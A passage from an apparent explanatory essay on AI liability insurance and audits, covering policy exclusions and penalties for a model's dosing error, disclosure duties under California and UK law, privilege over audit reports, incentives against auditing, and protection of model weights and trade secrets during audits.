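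If the auditor finds the dosing error in December 2026, a month before release, the insurer could exclude kidney injuries until the corrected model passes a retest, and then provide full cover.

Raising the premium makes little sense for a fault this specific. If the insurer expects the error to cause $100 million in claims, it would have to charge about $100 million to cover them. A higher premium is better suited to weaknesses that make many kinds of loss more likely, such as slow responses to security alerts. Refusing coverage makes sense when the developer won't correct a serious problem or won't disclose enough information for anyone to judge it.

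*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* recommends penalties proportionate to the breach. An insurer might give the developer 90 days to repair its monitoring and raise the deductible from $5 million to $20 million if the developer misses the deadline. This keeps the policy in force for injured people and gives the developer a reason to make the repair, without threatening all its cover over one missed test.

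An insurer's inspection can create duties to other people. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held a workers' compensation insurer liable to workers after its engineers carelessly inspected a construction hoist that later fell. Many states have since given insurers some protection from such liability, mainly for workplace inspections. Legislators could extend that protection to AI audits on condition that the insurer promptly tells the developer about any danger it finds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent catastrophe, but the dosing error wouldn't qualify as one.

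### What must the developer tell the insurer?

Even without an audit, an applicant can lose its cover by hiding something important. An insurer that rescinds a policy treats the contract as though it never existed, whereas cancellation only ends future cover. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires applicants to disclose material facts that they know and the insurer can't discover. An insurer there can rescind even if the applicant left out a fact by mistake. In many other states, applicants mainly have to answer the insurer's questions truthfully.

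Britain's Insurance Act 2015 is more forgiving of honest mistakes. If the insurer would have sold the policy at a higher price, it pays

claim × premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged

In the earlier pricing example, the insurer charged $14.6 million for a cleared model and $33.8 million for a flagged one. If a developer innocently failed to disclose the information that would have led to the flag, the insurer would pay only about $86 million of a $200 million claim. If the developer had hidden the information deliberately, the insurer could refuse the whole claim and keep the premium.

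A developer has a reason to welcome an audit, because an insurer that has read a warning can't easily claim years later that the developer concealed it. In California, an insurer can also lose the right to complain if it ignored an obvious hint. But the developer can't protect itself by handing over 141,006 test runs without explanation, because the British law requires a disclosure that is "reasonably clear and accessible". Both sides would benefit from a signed list of the files the auditor saw and the questions the developer answered.

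Rescission is harshest on the people who were injured, because there may be no money left to pay them. A law that made AI cover compulsory could require the insurer to pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

### Can injured people use the report?

The kidney patients' lawyers would ask for every audit report the developer had received. A report that mentioned unexplained dosing errors in 2027 would help show that managers knew of the danger and released or kept selling the model anyway.

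The developer might argue that the report is privileged, so it can withhold it from the other side. American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An audit for an insurance application usually serves a business purpose instead, and sending a lawyer's report to the insurer can end the protection.

This protection can be weak. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One, an American bank, in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from the security company Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand over the report because Mandiant would probably have written much the same one without any lawsuit.

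Lawyers can respond by restricting who sees the findings. According to Trout, lawyers provided by the insurer have in some cyber cases stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. The company is then less likely to leave evidence of negligence, but also less likely to fix the weakness. Trout proposes a legal duty to disclose incidents and safeguards, which would leave less to gain from secrecy.

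Another possible remedy is a narrow privilege for safety reviews. A 2005 American law protects certain analyses that hospitals send to registered patient-safety organisations, but injured patients can still get their original medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect the auditor's opinions while keeping test logs and staff warnings available to the court. The kidney patients would lose a convenient summary, but they could still prove what the developer knew.

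### Reasons not to look

A developer that expects to fix whatever an audit finds has little reason to avoid one, but it has more reason if the problems might be expensive to fix. In the earlier liability example, patients with $100 million of injuries could prove a fifth of their claims under negligence. If an audit report that managers had ignored let the patients prove every claim, the developer would owe another $80 million. False alarms also discourage audits, because a hostile lawyer could quote even a mistaken finding.

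Staff may respond to audits by reporting problems by phone instead of in writing, or by leaving out the test likely to give the worst result. An insurer can require a minimum set of tests and a written answer to every alert. The developer should also record why it dismissed a warning, since a good explanation written at the time will help its defence more than having no record.

A compulsory audit leaves the developer less choice if the penalty for skipping it is large enough. In Illinois, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and an audit that samples the developer's logs may cost that much or more. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so skipping an audit for a year could cost as much as $365 million.

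Employees can reveal what a company has chosen not to write down. Illinois prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the state, the federal government or certain colleagues, but doesn't list insurers or outside auditors among those recipients. An insurer could require the developer to let staff speak privately with the auditor and to promise not to punish them for it.

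### Protecting trade secrets and the model

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so every extra person with access adds some risk. The files also contain training methods that competitors would like to see. An insurer may cover several of those competitors and may want to share its findings with reinsurers.

Illinois allows developers to make auditors work on their premises, keep what they see confidential, and limit their notes. These restrictions are reasonable for model weights and for details of how to defeat a safeguard. An insurer needs the auditor's findings, the methods behind them, and a list of anything the auditor couldn't see, but it rarely needs the weights or those details.

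Under these restrictions, an auditor who took no notes in 2027 may be unable to prove in a later dispute what the developer showed it. The developer could instead keep the auditor's notes in a sealed file and give the insurer only the file's hash.
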